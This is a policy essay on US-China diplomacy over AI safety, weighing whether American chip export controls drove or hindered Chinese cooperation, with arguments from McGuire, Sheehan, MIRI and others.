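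In a DigiChina forum, Lee writes that Beijing at first slowed purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips while officials argued over whether the chips would deepen China's dependence. She describes a split between "security hawks", who would accept American chips only as a short-term measure, and people who want computing power for China's AI companies now. Aidan Powers-Riggs of CSIS adds in the same forum that Nvidia's chips come through factories in Taiwan, and that Beijing finds reliance on Taiwan harder to accept than reliance on an American company.

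The deterrence model doesn't explain this any better, because pressure didn't slow the effort. China also didn't take all the chips it could get after the concession, though an emboldened rival might be expected to. Lee thought shipments would show which camp was gaining ground. By that test, the hawks had lost some ground by October 2026, when Nvidia was selling licensed chips to China.

Beijing also had good reason to doubt that the permission would last. Jervis notes that leaders cannot bind their successors, so a state must plan for the chance that a friendly policy will turn hostile. A single administration had already reversed itself on chip sales, and a buyer that expects another reversal will keep building its own supply.

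China's drive to make its own chips is poor evidence of its intentions. Jervis notes that countries that depend on foreign supplies try to secure them even when they are content with the status quo. Chinese officials and scientists were also calling for "independent and controllable" technology before October 2022, so the controls made an existing aim more urgent.

Jervis warned against inferring a spiral from an exchange of hostile moves alone, and that caution applies to the American rules, China's bans on mineral exports and its investment in chips, which together look like one. The United States and Japan also answered each other's moves throughout the 1930s, ending with the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor. In his view those moves reflected an existing conflict more than a misunderstanding, because Japan would rather risk defeat than give up dominating China, and the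 United States would rather fight than let it. China's State Council set its aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 back in 2017, so at least part of the conflict over AI came before the controls.

### The case for maximum pressure

Chris McGuire led US policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council. Before the May 2026 Beijing summit, his *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* proposed limiting talks to safety and combining them with much tighter export controls.

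He argues that the Chinese government fears falling behind the United States more than it fears terrorists with dangerous models, and that it will refuse any limit that slows it down as long as it thinks it can catch up. He estimated China's lag at eight months and thought that closing the gaps in the export controls could extend it to 18 or 24 months. In his view, China would then have reason to want limits on American AI, would accept some itself, and would comply for fear of being caught breaking them.

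McGuire saw two alternatives. Washington could help China catch up and hope it behaves, or wait for a disaster to change Chinese minds, as the Cuban Missile Crisis had changed American and Soviet minds. Within nine months of that crisis, Washington and Moscow had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

The published results of 2026 are consistent with part of McGuire's argument. China accepted a channel for reporting incidents, which requires it to give up little, but no limit on developing AI. His claim that the Chinese government has "long sought" a safety dialogue is more doubtful, since his former colleague Julian Gewirtz recalls Americans pursuing a reluctant Beijing. McGuire also says that any agreement would be impossible to verify today, but he expects better American models to make China fear detection. He doesn't explain what the models would detect or how.

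Singer and Sheehan found that China's leaders loosen their control of domestic AI companies when they feel technologically weak. If that pattern holds, a two-year lag behind the United States could persuade Beijing to cut safety requirements to catch up.

Jervis found a similar oversight in an argument by Richard Perle, a US defence official. Perle said that if Americans were unsure of Soviet intentions, they should build more weapons, since being wrong would only waste money. He left out the possibility that a frightened Soviet Union would respond.

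Others doubt that so much pressure is necessary. Scott Singer agrees with McGuire that the Geneva talks failed and that Washington should not trade chips for safety promises, but he thinks China has since begun to take extreme risks seriously. He cites tests by the Shanghai AI Laboratory that produced results similar to Anthropic's, according to Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The tests are evidence that attitudes in China can change without a two-year American lead, though they don't commit the government. Paul Triolo, in the DigiChina forum, considers escalation a "dead end" that has damaged companies and allies without giving either country stable leverage.

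### Does China talk because America leads?

During the May summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that AI talks with China were possible "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). He doubted they would be happening if China were equally far ahead.

Bessent's remark could mean that the US lead makes Washington comfortable enough to talk, or that it makes Beijing want to talk. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports it as an explanation of Beijing's interest. In September, Bessent again mentioned the lead, alongside American openness to discussing shared risks (Reuters, *Bessent says US open to discussing shared AI risks with China*, 2026). The claim is hard to dispute as a description of Washington's attitude, since Bessent helps to set that attitude.

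The US lead alone cannot explain why Beijing became more receptive, because the United States was also ahead in 2023, when Beijing was rebuffing Washington, and in 2024, when China sent diplomats to Geneva to complain about the controls.

Bessent's claim is stronger if it refers to a particular capability. By Lee's account, Mythos alarmed Chinese officials because Americans had it and China did not. But this is an argument about what American laboratories built, and it supports the chip controls only if China would otherwise have had a similar model by then. Bessent evidently sees no conflict between talks and controls. After Shenzhen, he said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

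### AI safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan expects less from American pressure. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he argues that strong binding agreements are probably out of reach for now, but that each government can still make its own AI safer because doing so protects its own country, whatever the other does. He calls this "AI safety in parallel". The most important decisions would then be domestic, which fits the evidence that Chinese safety language mostly follows domestic advice and the progress of AI.

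Sheehan still wants talks, in which the two governments could exchange methods of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. Some of this knowledge would also help a rival build better models, so he would share only what improves safety far more than capability, such as a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

Through talks, each side would also learn how seriously the other takes a risk. Without that information, leaders on both sides will assume their rival is racing recklessly. Sheehan doesn't expect Americans to trust Chinese assurances, but he thinks experienced officials can tell whether their counterparts have worked on a problem.

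The proposal's weakness is that learning more about the other country's safety practices may be discouraging. If American officials learned that a Chinese laboratory had skipped its tests, they might conclude that the United States was losing its lead by being cautious. Parallel action also gives neither government a way to stop the other from building something dangerous. Sheehan concedes that his approach "might well prove insufficient". He also rules out bargaining over chips, because he thinks a country that adopts safety measures as a concession will carry them out half-heartedly.

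Before the September summit, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat writing for ChinaTalk, asked 13 experts to rate the chances of productive US-China talks on 12 topics. The seven former officials who had negotiated with China gave only two topics a better than even chance, nuclear risk and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The other six, from unofficial dialogues and AI safety work, were more hopeful on nearly every topic. Kimmel found most of the participants through his own contacts, so they are not a representative sample.

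### Promising signals

In a July 2026 memo, MIRI argued that China has consistently shown a desire to coordinate on AI. Its best evidence against a simple spiral is a speech that Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, gave to the Security Council on 18 July 2023, nine months after the first chip rule. Zhang said that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". He was describing loss of control to other governments three years before Xi named it in Shanghai.

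The speech also weakens any match between Chinese warnings and American pressure, because it came 284 days after the most recent tightening.

MIRI's memo provides much stronger evidence that China is willing to talk than that it is willing to accept limits. Almost all of the evidence consists of statements, and several of the most alarming ones come from scientists such as Yi Zeng, who does not speak for the government. McGuire could accept all of it and still predict that China will refuse limits. Kimmel adds that a government may seek talks to look responsible or to delay binding rules.

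MIRI's supporters can reply that governments normally state a position before they negotiate over it. Xi's agreement to a channel for AI incidents, two months after the memo, gives this argument some support. Whether China reports an embarrassing incident through that channel would be a much better test than another speech.

### Two inferences that don't follow

An increase in Chinese safety language after October 2022 does not show that the controls did no harm, though people who defend them sometimes argue that it does. Officials might have said even more without the controls. Suppose that Chinese bodies issued ten serious warnings in four years but would otherwise have issued fifteen. The language would have increased in both cases, but the controls would have prevented five warnings. Nobody knows how many warnings Chinese bodies would actually have issued without the controls.

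The controls may also have done harm that does not appear in the texts. Gewirtz says they contributed to Beijing's early reluctance to talk, which would not show up in a count of warnings. The same problem affects the more ambitious claim that language about AI safety increased because the pressure worked.

Critics of the controls are also wrong to infer from China's complaints that the controls blocked cooperation. A negotiator may gain something by complaining about a restriction even if it doesn't affect what he will agree to. For example, Xi agreed to the 2024 nuclear statement six months after his diplomats complained in Geneva. Chen's essay also shows that complaints continued after Washington loosened its rules.

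After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, Beijing suspended several military and law enforcement dialogues and the talks on climate change in protest, as Kimmel recalls. It is not known to have done anything similar over the chip rule of November 2026. The complaints may still be sincere, but a delay of uncertain length in the first talks is a much smaller effect than blocked cooperation.
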